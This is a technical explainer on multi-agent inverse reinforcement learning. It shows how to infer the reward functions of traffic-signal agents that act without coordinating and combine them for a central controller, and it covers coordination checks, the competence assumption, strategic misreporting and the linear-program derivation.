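# Inferring several agents' reward functions from uncoordinated behaviour and combining them for a central controller

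## The task and the concepts it needs

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for working out an agent's goals from its behaviour. Given a record of what the agent did in various situations, IRL finds a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each situation and action, under which the recorded behaviour scores well. Most research on IRL concerns a single agent. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues, 2010) extended it to several agents that act without coordinating. It also added a stage in which a central controller directs all the agents to maximise a weighted sum of the inferred reward functions.

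Their example is a small road network with four intersections, each with its own agent running the signals. An agent has four actions, one for each pattern of green lights: north–south traffic, east–west traffic, and two patterns of paired left turns. It observes whether the traffic waiting for each pattern is low, medium or high, then picks a pattern, which stays green until the agent picks another. Two of the intersections lie near a highway, and the agents there give priority to north–south traffic. Each agent clears its own queues without planning for the network as a whole.

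Whoever manages the network would prefer one controller for all four signals, perhaps with more weight on highway traffic. But nobody has written down what each agent is optimising. Natarajan and colleagues had human operators in mind, who may run a junction well without being able to state their criterion. In the simulation, hand-written rules stand in for the operators.

### The procedure

Getting from the separate agents to a controller takes six steps.

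1. Check the behaviour: whether each agent pursued its own ends, how competently, and whether it was reacting to the others.
2. Infer a reward function for each agent, under which what it did was good or nearly so.
3. Separate the part of each reward that reflects the agent's own interests from the part that reflects concern for other agents.
4. Put the rewards on a common scale and choose a weight for each agent.
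5. Compute the joint policy, meaning the controller's choice of action for all the agents in every situation.
6. Test that policy, against the original agents and in conditions that the record did not contain.

Natarajan and colleagues inferred the rewards, computed a joint policy and tested it in simulation. They took the weights as known, and set them equal when inferring the rewards. The third step comes from later work by Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, which models an agent's reward as its own interests plus a weighted share of everyone else's. The distinction between an agent's own interests and its concern for others hardly matters for traffic signals, but it matters for people because the controller will add their rewards together. If one person gives way to a neighbour out of kindness, the neighbour's interests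 are part of both reward functions, and a plain sum counts them twice.

### One agent: states, policies and values

The standard model of a single agent acting over time is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has four parts. For one of the signals, the states are the possible combinations of traffic readings. With three levels for each of four patterns, there are $3^4 = 81$ states. The actions are the four light patterns. The transition probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that the next readings are $s'$ if the agent shows pattern $a$ when the readings are $s$. The reward $r(s,a)$ is the score for showing pattern $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Designers of signal controllers usually choose a reward that represents delay, throughput or queue length, as *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control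 for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) describes.

A policy, written $\pi$, gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, in each state. In the 2010 simulation, the agents' policies were short lists of rules. One list begins: if the traffic for pattern 1 is high, show pattern 1; otherwise, if the traffic for pattern 4 is high, show pattern 4; otherwise, if the traffic for pattern 1 is medium, show pattern 1.

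To compare policies one needs a measure of how well each does in the long run. The value of a state under a policy is the reward an agent can expect to collect from that state onwards if it follows the policy. A signal never finishes its work, so the plain total may grow without limit. The usual remedy is discounting, which shrinks later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 at every step:

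$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right].$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds only about 0.35 to the value.

Natarajan and colleagues use the long-run average instead. Their reason is that discounting can lead to short-sighted policies, whereas under an average a reward is worth the same whenever it arrives. Write $\rho$ for the average reward per step under the policy. The difference $r(s,a) - \rho$ is the average-adjusted reward of the step, and the value of a state satisfies

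$$V^\pi(s) = r(s,\pi(s)) - \rho + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, V^\pi(s').$$

Suppose a signal's rewards repeat 4, 1, 1 forever. The average is 2, so the average-adjusted rewards are +2, −1 and −1. Value in this sense measures how far an agent gets ahead of or behind its own average by starting in one state rather than another.

### Running the problem backwards

Reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for the unknown reward in a Markov decision process (MDP), given the rest of the MDP and either a policy or recorded trajectories (sequences of states and actions). *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) follows the field's custom of calling the observed agent the expert and the observing algorithm the learner. The word "expert" can mislead, since the observed agent may be just a list of if-then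 rules, as it is here.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises the whole set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. The set is large, and it always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, under which all policies are equally good. To choose from this set, Ng and Russell look for the reward that makes the observed policy better than the alternatives by the widest margin. This turns the search into a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. Natarajan and colleagues derive their method the same way, but with average rewards instead of discounted ones.

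Real agents make mistakes, and a method that insists on perfect behaviour may find no sensible reward at all. A common way of allowing for error is Boltzmann choice, or noisy rationality, in which an agent picks better actions more often but not always:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and continuing from there, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. If two actions differ in value by 1, an agent with $\beta = 1$ takes the better one about 73% of the time, and an agent with $\beta = 5$ more than 99% of the time. At $\beta = 0$ it chooses at random. Natarajan and colleagues also put the formula to a different use: once they have the rewards, their controller selects its own actions by it.

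### Several agents, and one controller over them

A Markov game extends an MDP from one decision-maker to several, each with its own actions and reward, and the next state may depend on what all of them do. The four signals, viewed as one network, form a Markov game because a car that leaves one queue may join the next one along its route.

In a game, an agent's best policy depends on what the other agents do. In *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021) explain that if all agents but one keep their policies fixed, they become part of the remaining agent's environment, and the game reduces to an MDP for that agent. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is optimal in the MDP that the others create, so no agent gains by changing its own policy alone.

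An equilibrium in this sense need not be good for the group. Bergerson (2021), in a review also titled *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describes a game in which two drivers approach a crossing from perpendicular streets. Each cell of the table lists driver A's reward first, then driver B's.

| | B stops | B goes |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| A goes | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

The total reward is highest, at 8, when both drivers stop. But each could then gain by going, so this outcome is not an equilibrium and self-interested drivers will not settle on it. One driver going while the other stops is an equilibrium, with a total reward of 6. In another equilibrium, each driver independently tosses a coin to decide whether to go. Both then go a quarter of the time, and the expected total is 5.

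A central controller can. It turns the game back into an MDP with a single decision-maker, whose action in each state is a joint action $\mathbf{a}$, one action for every agent. Its reward is the joint objective

$$R_w(s, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\, r_i(s, \mathbf{a}),$$

where $M$ is the number of agents, $r_i$ the inferred reward of agent $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. With equal weights the controller in the driving game tells both drivers to stop. The weights can overturn that. If they add up to 1 and driver A's exceeds three quarters, the best joint action is for A to go and B to stop.

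Controlling the signals jointly makes the problem much larger. Four signals with 81 states each have $81^4$ joint states, about 43 million, and with four actions each they have $4^4 = 256$ joint actions. A shorter account of the scheme by Natarajan and colleagues gives the controller 16 actions, which counts individual actions rather than combinations. Natarajan and colleagues judged a single linear program over all four agents impossible to solve, so they inferred each signal's reward separately and combined the agents only in the controller.

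### Why infer rewards when one could copy the behaviour

Imitation learning skips reward inference and directly trains a policy to do what the observed agents did. Some traffic signal controllers, including *FitLight* (2025), are built on this principle. Imitation can be enough when the demonstrations already serve the group. For instance, *R2BC* (2025) trains a team from separate demonstrations for each member, in tasks where all members share one reward.

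Copying uncoordinated agents, however, also copies their lack of coordination. A controller that copied the two drivers would reproduce their total of 6, or 5 if they had been tossing coins. Given their reward functions, it could look for a better joint action and find the one that totals 8. Similarly, the recorded rules for the traffic signals contain no instruction to hold traffic back at one intersection to spare another, because no agent had a reason to do so. In the 2010 simulation, the controller ended up with less congestion than the rules it had learned from.

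Copying experts' behaviour can give poor results even when the copies continue to act as separate agents. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) includes examples of Markov games in which the learned policies exactly match the experts' frequencies of states and actions but are still far from any Nash equilibrium, so an agent facing these copies could gain by changing its own policy.

An older and more general argument is that rewards transfer better than policies. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell's description of the reward function as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Arora and Doshi explain that a slight change in the environment, such as noisier transitions, can make a learned policy useless, while the reward still applies and can be used to compute a new policy. A reward written by hand would work equally well if anyone could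 write one reliably, but Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, regard this as especially hard with several agents.

Fu and colleagues also argue for inferring a reward rather than simply imitating behaviour, because a reward is useful in a new setting. They add that most inverse methods will not produce good results there, because many different rewards fit the same behaviour and may disagree about anything the behaviour did not reveal. This is a problem for a central controller, which is a new setting by design. In the driving game, the controller's advantage depends entirely on the entry for both drivers stopping, but if A always goes and B always stops, the record contains no instance of it. So the scheme needs rewards that not only explain what the agents did but are also right about joint actions they never took.

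### Who might use it

Natarajan and colleagues develop one application in detail, a simulated road network, and the evidence for other uses is indirect. In robotics, Arora and Doshi describe work in which a learner tries to get past mobile robots patrolling a narrow hallway by inferring their preferences and route. The learner uses these inferences to predict the patrollers' behaviour, not to build a central controller. For systems that serve several people at once, Bergerson suggests that multi-agent IRL may be able to coordinate agents towards the most beneficial social outcome, but reports no experiment testing this.

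## Checking what the observed behaviour can be assumed to be

The rewards that can be inferred from recorded behaviour depend on how the agents chose. Suppose that in every recorded encounter between the two drivers at the crossing, A goes and B stops. If each driver chose alone, the record implies that A prefers going to stopping when B stops, and that B prefers stopping to going when A goes. Both are true of the rewards in the table. If a coordinator chose for both drivers and weighted them equally, the record implies that no other pair of actions has a higher total reward. That is false, because A going and B stopping totals 6, while both stopping totals 8.

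An observer who wrongly assumed that the drivers were coordinated would therefore infer rewards under which they are already doing as well as they can. A controller that maximised those rewards would have no reason to change their behaviour, so the drivers would miss the possible gain from 6 to 8.

### Four ways the agents can be related

The observer has to work out which of four situations produced the record.

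| Relation between the agents | Example | What a central controller could add |
|---|---|---|
| They do not affect one another | Traffic signals in two distant towns | Nothing, if each agent already chooses well |
| Each pursues its own reward and responds to the others | The two drivers at the crossing | Joint actions that self-interested agents will not settle on |
| They share a goal but cannot synchronise | Two operators who both want the whole network clear but have no way to talk | Synchronised actions |
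| A coordinator already directs them | Signals run from one traffic centre | A different set of weights, or better planning |

If the agents do not affect one another, the joint objective is a weighted sum of terms that each depend on only one agent's states and actions. For any positive weights, maximising the sum means maximising each term separately, so a central controller is least useful in this case. This is also the case in which inferring each agent's reward separately is safest.

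The other situations make the inference harder. When self-interested agents respond to one another, each agent's action depends on both its reward and what it expects the others to do, so the observer needs an equilibrium method or some other model of those expectations. When a coordinator chooses the actions, the choices depend only on the weighted total of the agents' rewards, so the observer cannot infer from them how that total divides among the agents.

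### What the 2010 scheme assumes

Natarajan and colleagues describe all four situations at different points in their paper. In the abstract, they describe learning from "uncoordinated behavior". In the introduction, they write that each signal optimises traffic at its own intersection, but also that the agents "act independently to achieve a common goal", which describes a team that cannot synchronise. In their list of contributions, they assume a centralised mediator who controls the agents' policies to maximise the weighted sum of rewards. The observer sees only the individual agents' actions, not the mediator.

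Their mathematics starts from the mediator, and its main condition is that the observed joint action leads to states at least as valuable, by the weighted sum, as any alternative joint action. But rewards that satisfy this condition make the recorded behaviour optimal for the controller too. If the condition had held in the experiment, the controller could not have outperformed the recorded rules by its own measure.

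Natarajan and colleagues then infer each signal's reward separately, as if the signals did not affect one another. The experiment fits neither assumption, because each signal follows its own hand-written rule with no mediator, and cars pass from one intersection to the next.

*General-Sum Multi-Agent Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (Neumeyer, Oliehoek and Gavrila, 2021) summarises the 2010 scheme as assuming a centralised controller, a weighted cooperative reward and no interaction between the agents. This summary fairly describes the formulas but not the simulated roads.

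The mismatch may have done little harm in this experiment, because the hand-written rules depend only on the queues at their own intersection and never adapt to a neighbour. For any one signal, the other three are just a source of arriving cars. This approximation is still imperfect, because the arrivals depend on the neighbours' lights, which the signal's own 81 states do not include. The gap between the assumption and the behaviour would be wider with human operators, who can notice what a neighbour does and adjust.

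### How much a wrong assumption distorts the rewards

The cost of such a mismatch can be measured in simulation, where the true rewards are known. Muench, Oliehoek and Gavrila (2020), in *Diversity in Action*, simulated two agents, such as pedestrians, walking towards a common goal from starting points 40 units apart. Both agents received the same reward at each step:

$$r = -\left[\alpha_1 \sum_{i=1}^{2} x_i^2 + \alpha_2 \sum_{i=1}^{2} u_i^2 + \alpha_3 \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{2} u_i\Big)^2\right].$$

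Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the agents' positions relative to the goal, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are their moves. The three terms penalise distance from the goal, large moves, and moves that do not cancel out. The true values of $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$ were 0.2, 1.0 and 3.0. The agents were noisily rational, as described by the Boltzmann formula, so their moves varied from run to run.

Muench and colleagues generated 2,000 coordinated runs and 2,000 uncoordinated runs, each 14 steps long. In the coordinated runs, one decision-maker picked both agents' moves together. In the uncoordinated runs, each agent knew the other's policy but not its next move. The average paths were practically identical, so an observer who looked only at averages could not have told the two versions apart.

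Coordination did change the variation around the average. The correlation between the two agents' deviations was −0.1 without coordination and −0.7 with it, and the variance of the moves was 1.9 times as large with coordination. When one decision-maker picks both moves, it can offset an unusually large move by one agent with an opposite move by the other, which keeps the third penalty small. An agent that cannot count on the other to offset its moves has to stay closer to the average path.

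The two figures are consistent. When the reward is quadratic, as it is here, coordination multiplies the variance of each agent's moves by roughly $1/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the agents. For $\rho = -0.7$, this factor is 1.96.

Muench and colleagues then tried to recover the reward with an algorithm that assumes no coordination. It returned the true values on the uncoordinated runs, but on the coordinated runs it returned 0.1, 0.5 and 1.6, each about half the true value. The algorithm could not represent one agent compensating for the other, so it modelled the extra variation as weaker preferences about the outcome.

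Halving an agent's whole reward function leaves its best policy unchanged, so checking the agents one at a time would not reveal the error. The error matters once a controller adds the rewards. If two of four agents had been coordinating with each other and the other two had not, this method would have the unintended effect of roughly halving the coordinating pair's influence on the joint objective.

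Many researchers who model traffic take a more damaging shortcut, treating every other road user as a moving obstacle whose path is fixed in advance. Muench and colleagues tested this shortcut on uncoordinated agents with different rewards, using three random seeds.

| | Distance to goal ($\alpha_1$) | Size of moves ($\alpha_2$) | Interaction ($\alpha_3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, true value | 0.4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
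| Agent 1, inferred | about 0.25 | about 1.03 | about 1.95 |
| Agent 1, inferred ÷ true | 0.61–0.62 | 0.68–0.70 | 0.78 |
| Agent 2, true value | 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Agent 2, inferred | about 0.12 | about 0.72 | about 2.05 |
| Agent 2, inferred ÷ true | 0.61–0.62 | 0.71–0.72 | 0.68–0.69 |

Every inferred parameter was too small, but by a different factor, so rescaling cannot correct them. For agent 1, the true interaction term is 6.25 times as large as the distance term, but the inferred ratio is about 7.9. A controller using these values would therefore give up too much progress towards the goal to balance the two agents' moves. An algorithm that modelled both agents as choosing separately recovered all six values.

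In the 2021 version of this work, Neumeyer and colleagues examined when the moving-obstacle assumption is good enough. In one test, two agents crossed paths and each received a penalty for coming close to the other. The true penalty was 8 for each agent. The moving-obstacle method estimated 6.1 and 6.3, and the method that modelled both agents estimated 7.1 and 7.3. Both methods predicted new behaviour far better than a model with no interaction.

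In another test, agent 2 wanted to be near agent 1, and agent 1 wanted agent 2 to reach a certain place, so agent 1 went there itself to lead agent 2 along. The true strength of agent 1's wish was 25, but the moving-obstacle method estimated it at 0. That method treats agent 2's path as fixed in advance, so agent 1 cannot affect it and agent 1's behaviour provides no evidence of the wish. It fitted the movements with wrong values for other parameters, estimating agent 1's dislike of speed at 3.4 and agent 2's at 18, when both were 10. The method that modelled both agents estimated the wish's strength at 23.9.

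So the shortcut can work when agents only avoid one another, but it fails when they act to change what the others do. Traffic operators might well do this, for instance by holding back cars so that a neighbouring operator changes the lights. People would also be harder to fit than these agents, which were all simulated and made mistakes in roughly the way the inference methods assumed.

### A check on the record: correlation given the state

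The difference between −0.1 and −0.7 suggests a practical test for coordination. If two agents choose separately on the basis of the same observed state $s$, the probability of a pair of actions is the product of the separate probabilities:

$$\pi(a_1, a_2 \mid s) = \pi_1(a_1 \mid s)\, \pi_2(a_2 \mid s).$$

Once the state is accounted for, knowing what one agent did should not help to predict what the other did at the same moment. To check this, the observer predicts each agent's action from the state, subtracts the prediction from the agent's action, and correlates the two agents' remainders. For traffic signals, the action can be coded as 1 when a signal shows north–south green and 0 otherwise.

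Accounting for the state is essential. Suppose two signals each show north–south green 90% of the time in the rush hour and 10% of the time otherwise, with the record split evenly between the two periods. Within each period their actions are independent, but over the whole record they have a correlation of 0.64 because both signals respond to the hour. The correlation of −0.1 that Muench and colleagues found without coordination probably has a similar cause. They measured deviations from the average path, and each agent adjusts its next move to where both agents have ended up.

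The same example shows the check's main weakness. If the record omits the time of day, the observer cannot account for it and finds a correlation of 0.64 between two signals that nobody coordinates. Any information that the agents share and the observer lacks has this effect. For example, two operators may hear on the radio that a football match has ended and both favour the road from the stadium.

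Economists who infer the motives of competing firms know this problem well. *Rationalization and Identification of Binary Games with Correlated Types* (2016) explains that players' actions can be correlated because all the players see a factor that the researcher does not.

 

Correlation can also arise when agents switch between equilibria. If driver A goes and B stops on some days, and the reverse happens on others, the pooled data show a perfect negative correlation, even though each driver chooses alone every day. De Paula and Tang (2020), in *Testable Implications of Multiple Equilibria in Discrete Games with Correlated Types*, separate this cause from hidden shared information by comparing players across similar games. Here, the observer would compare one driver's actions on Monday with the other's on Tuesday. If the news on different days is unrelated, news that both heard on Monday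 cannot link these actions, but a habit that lasts several days can. The comparison cannot distinguish a coordinator from a hidden signal, since both act on the agents at the same time. To tell these apart, the observer has to find out what the agents could see and whether they could communicate.

A correlation near zero is not conclusive either, because a coordinator that always gives the same orders in the same state leaves no variation to correlate. The hand-written rules of 2010 also fix the action for each state, so the check could not distinguish them from such a coordinator. A better test in that case is whether a signal's action depends on queues at the other intersections once its own queues are accounted for. It usually would under a coordinator, but never does under the 2010 rules. There may also be too little data to compare identical situations. Natarajan and colleagues had about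 15,000 observations per signal against 43 million joint states, so an observer would need a model to predict the actions.

Snow and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse RL for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination*, test for a coordinator without using correlation. They check whether there are individual utility functions and positive weights for which the group's choices maximise the weighted sum of utilities within a shared limit. They use a linear program for exact data and a statistical detector for noisy measurements. Their main example is a group of drones tracked by radar. The test suits agents that share a budget, such as base stations dividing up radio spectrum. It does not directly apply to a road network, because each agent's utility in their model depends only on its own actions.

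### Whether the agents were competent

Inferring a reward from behaviour also requires an assumption about how well the agents pursued it. Suppose the record shows both drivers repeatedly entering the crossing at the same time. An observer who assumes the drivers are competent and self-interested must conclude that each prefers this to waiting while the other goes. If a hedge blocked their view, the observer has mistaken an error for a preference, and a controller that relied on that conclusion might send both drivers through together.

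Random errors are easier to handle than systematic ones because the Boltzmann formula allows for them. Under that formula, however, choices depend only on the product of the reliability $\beta$ and the difference in value between the actions. An agent with $\beta = 5$ and a difference of 0.2 therefore chooses the same way as an agent with $\beta = 1$ and a difference of 1. If the observer assumes the same $\beta$ for everyone, a careless agent looks like one that cares little about the outcome, and its interests count for less when the rewards are added. A systematic error, such as always underestimating one queue, distorts the relative values of outcomes in the inferred reward as well as its scale.

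The method in the 2010 experiment assumes competence, because it looks for rewards that make the recorded actions optimal. Yet Natarajan and colleagues conclude that their learner can perform optimally even when it learns from a "sub-optimal expert". They explain that the hand-written rules favour one intersection and let traffic build up at the others. The improvement could therefore have come from coordinating the signals or from correcting poor rules at individual signals. Letting each signal optimise its own inferred reward, with no central controller, would have shown how much each contributed.

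Researchers have relaxed the assumption in several ways, but each requires some other knowledge. Wang and Klabjan (2018), in *Competitive Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*, drop the requirement of optimal play in zero-sum games, but still assume that the experts perform decently. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) combines one optimal expert with several weaker ones, and needs a known limit on how far each weaker expert falls short. Those experts all pursue the same reward, whereas each agent in the central-controller scheme may have a different one, so there is usually no better expert with the same reward to compare an agent with. Bergerson suggests comparing general models of noise with models of specific human biases. The bias models would help most where the errors are systematic.

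An observer can look for signs of incompetence before inferring anything. An agent might choose differently when it faces the same situation twice, or change its behaviour with practice or better information. If operators handle a junction differently once they can see the whole queue, their earlier choices were poor evidence of what they wanted.

### Whether the agents were acting for the observer

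So far we have assumed that the agents behave as they would if unobserved. This assumption becomes doubtful once they know their behaviour will set the controller's objective. An agent can then gain by acting as if it cared more than it does, or about different things.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that adapts easily to traffic. Two operators each care only about green time on their own road. Plan A gives each road 0.5 units, and plan B gives 0.75 to operator 1's road and nothing to operator 2's. If both operators behave honestly and are weighted equally, plan A wins with a total of 1 against 0.75. Now suppose operator 1 acts as if each unit of green time on the other road cancelled out a unit on its own.

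| | Operator 1's apparent reward | Operator 2's reward | Apparent total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Plan B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The controller switches to plan B, so operator 1 gains 0.25, operator 2 loses 0.5, and the true total falls. Rescaling does not prevent this. If the observer shrinks operator 1's apparent reward until its vector of two coefficients is as long as operator 2's, plan B still scores higher, 0.53 to 0.5.

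In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) analyse almost exactly this scheme: infer each person's reward separately, combine the rewards, and compute a policy for the combination. They ask when each person has a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the others do. Using Allan Gibbard's theorem about voting, they show that when the demonstrations themselves matter little to the people giving them, a deterministic procedure gives everyone a dominant strategy only if it allows just two possible outcomes or lets a single person decide.

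They also tested a related method that pools everyone's demonstrations before inferring a single reward. In a small grid world, one simulated person did best by acting honestly when the other person had similar interests, but by taking a misleading path when the other person valued something entirely different.

A follow-up by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms*, explains how to construct the misleading path. The pooled method matches the average of the demonstrations. If one person wants a robot to spend 10 steps in some area and the other person demonstrates 2, the first should demonstrate 18 to bring the average to 10. A computer can find the best such demonstration quickly, so the calculation is not hard enough to prevent this kind of manipulation.

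Operators have some reason not to fake a preference, because they have to live with the resulting queues while the observation lasts. Fickinger and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy if people care enough about the direct results of their demonstrations compared with what the robot does later. In their grid world, the weight on those results had to exceed about 100. Smaller weights also help. In a vote with three people and three options, the share of preferences open to manipulation fell from a third to a ninth when the demonstration counted as much as the outcome.

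Faking is more likely to be worthwhile with a traffic controller, because observation is short and the controller may run for years. If operator 1 loses 0.5 units a day by faking for 30 days, a gain of 0.25 units a day makes up the loss within 60 days of the controller's start.

Another defence is to change how the controller combines the rewards. Kleine Buening and colleagues study systems that learn from people's comparisons between outputs. They replace the average of the inferred rewards with a median, which one extreme report can shift only slightly. Their guarantee assumes that the system can adjust each feature of the outcome independently, which is not true of signals at a crossing, where green time for one road is red time for another. They also prove that, with $k$ people, any method that fully removes the incentive to misreport can achieve only $1/k$ of the best possible total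 in the worst case.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) examines rules that count only which option each person prefers in each decision. Under these rules, exaggerating the strength of a preference has no effect, but a strong preference counts no more than a weak one. The paper shows that picking one person at random and following that person's preferences also removes the incentive to misreport. In the example with two operators, this would produce plan A and plan B half the time each, for an average total of 0.875. That is better than the 0.75 that results from successful exaggeration, but worse than the 1 that honest behaviour would allow. The analysis covers a fixed set of separate decisions, whereas a traffic controller's choices change the situations it faces next.

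The simplest precaution is to use behaviour recorded before the agents knew about the controller. The observer can compare this record with later behaviour, and a sudden change after the controller is announced is a warning sign. This precaution works only while the original record remains relevant. If the controller's designers keep updating the inferred rewards from new behaviour, the agents again have a reason to adjust their behaviour to influence the results.

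## Inferring each agent's reward separately

A record that passes these checks contains only situations and actions. Natarajan and colleagues infer rewards from it with a linear program, which searches for reward values under which every recorded action was the best one available. A signal with two states illustrates the whole calculation. The queue is short in state S and long in state L. The table gives the probability that the queue will be short at the next step.

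| Current state | After the observed action | After the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| S (short queue) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| L (long queue) | 0.6 | 0.1 |

In each state, $a_1$ denotes the action the agent took, and $a$ denotes one it could have taken instead. The light pattern that $a_1$ refers to may differ from state to state.

### From values to a condition on rewards

Let $P_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$, with one row for each current state and one column for each next state. Let $\theta$ be the vector of average-adjusted rewards $r - \rho$, one for each state. With $I$ as the identity matrix, the value equation for average rewards becomes

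$$V = \theta + P_{a_1} V, \qquad\text{or}\qquad (I - P_{a_1})\,V = \theta.$$

The observed behaviour is optimal if the agent could never gain by taking an alternative once and then returning to its usual behaviour. For each alternative $a$, this means that in every state

$$r + P_{a_1}V - \rho \;\ge\; r + P_a V - \rho.$$

The reward and the average appear on both sides and cancel. What remains is $(P_{a_1} - P_a)V \ge 0$: the observed action must lead to states that are on average at least as valuable as those the alternative leads to. Substituting for $V$ gives the condition at the centre of the method,

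$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - P_{a_1})^{-1}\theta \;\ge\; 0.$$

Ng and Russell's condition for discounted rewards, which The Gradient sets out, differs only in having $\gamma P_{a_1}$ inside the inverse.

In the two-state example, the condition follows without any matrix algebra. Subtracting the value equation for L from the one for S gives

$$V_S - V_L = (\theta_S - \theta_L) + (0.9 - 0.6)(V_S - V_L), \qquad\text{so}\qquad V_S - V_L = \frac{\theta_S - \theta_L}{0.7}.$$

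The observed action's value exceeds the alternative's by $0.4\,(V_S - V_L)$ in state S and by $0.5\,(V_S - V_L)$ in state L. Both differences are nonnegative as long as $\theta_S \ge \theta_L$. The behaviour therefore shows only that the signal's reward is no higher for a long queue than for a short one.

The reward terms in the middle of the derivation cancel only if the reward depends on the state alone, because the left side of the inequality contains the reward for the observed action and the right side should contain the reward for the alternative. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make this assumption explicit by writing the reward as $R(s)$ from the start. Natarajan and colleagues define a reward that also depends on the action, but put the observed action's reward on both sides.

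This restriction excludes some plausible motives. An operator may dislike changing the lights because each change wastes a few seconds. The signal's 81 states describe the queues but not which pattern is currently green, so no reward on those states can represent this dislike. The restriction is even more severe for the two drivers at the crossing, who face a single situation, because a reward that depends only on the state would be the same whatever they did.

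*Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lin, Adams and Beling, 2018) keeps the reward of each action in the comparison, which increases the number of unknowns. One signal has 81 unknown rewards if they depend only on its state, 324 if they also depend on its own action, and 20,736 if they depend on the actions of all four signals.

### A matrix that has no inverse

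The condition contains $(I - P_{a_1})^{-1}$, which does not exist. Each row of $P_{a_1}$ sums to 1, so multiplying the matrix by a vector of equal numbers returns the same vector. This means $I - P_{a_1}$ maps any such nonzero vector to zero, so it cannot be inverted. For the same reason, adding 10 to every state's value leaves the value equation true, so the equation determines the differences between values but not their level.

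Natarajan and colleagues replace the matrix with $I - (1-\varepsilon)P_{a_1}$ for some small $\varepsilon$, which does have an inverse. In the example, let $\theta = (1, -1)$, so that a short queue has reward 1 and a long one has reward −1. The values of S and L are about 71.8 and 69.0 when $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and about 7,143 and 7,140 when $\varepsilon = 0.0001$. The values themselves depend heavily on $\varepsilon$, but their difference approaches 2.86 as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, and only the difference affects the condition. If $\varepsilon$ is too small, however, rounding errors grow because the computer has to find a small difference between very large numbers.

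Natarajan and colleagues warn against confusing $1-\varepsilon$ with a discount factor, because they do not use it later to select actions. But in the inference step, the algebra is exactly Ng and Russell's with $\gamma = 1-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a reward loses half its weight after 69 steps. Choosing average rewards over discounted ones therefore makes little difference to the inferred rewards, and matters mainly when the controller uses them.

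Xia and Glynn (2016), in *A Generalized Fundamental Matrix for Computing Fundamental Quantities of Markov Systems*, trace an exact repair to a 1960 book by Kemeny and Snell and give a more convenient version. Their version has no $\varepsilon$ to choose and adds the same row of numbers to every row of $I - P$. The result has an inverse, and the differences between values are exactly right, as long as those numbers do not sum to zero and the process can get from any state to any other without falling into a fixed cycle. Adding the row $(1, 0)$ in the example gives values of 0.71 and −2.14, which again differ by 2.86.

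### Choosing one reward from many

Many rewards satisfy $\theta_S \ge \theta_L$, including $(1, -1)$, $(0.2, 0.1)$, $(50, 3)$ and the all-zero reward $(0, 0)$, which would give the controller nothing to maximise.

To avoid it, the program looks for the reward that separates the observed action most clearly from its closest rival:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \sum_{s}\,\min_{a \ne a_1}\Big[(P_{a_1} - P_a)\big(I - (1-\varepsilon)P_{a_1}\big)^{-1}\theta\Big]_s \;-\; \lambda\,\lVert\theta\rVert$$

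subject to the optimality condition and to $|\theta_s| \le \theta_{\max}$ in every state. The first term is the margin. In each state, it measures how far the observed action beats the second-best one, so a huge lead over a hopeless alternative cannot hide a narrow lead over a good one. The second term penalises large rewards, with $\lambda$ setting how heavily.

Doubling every reward doubles the margin, so without the bound $\theta_{\max}$, and with a small enough penalty, the rewards would grow without limit. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) introduce the bound for this reason, and the penalty to get a reward that is zero in most states.

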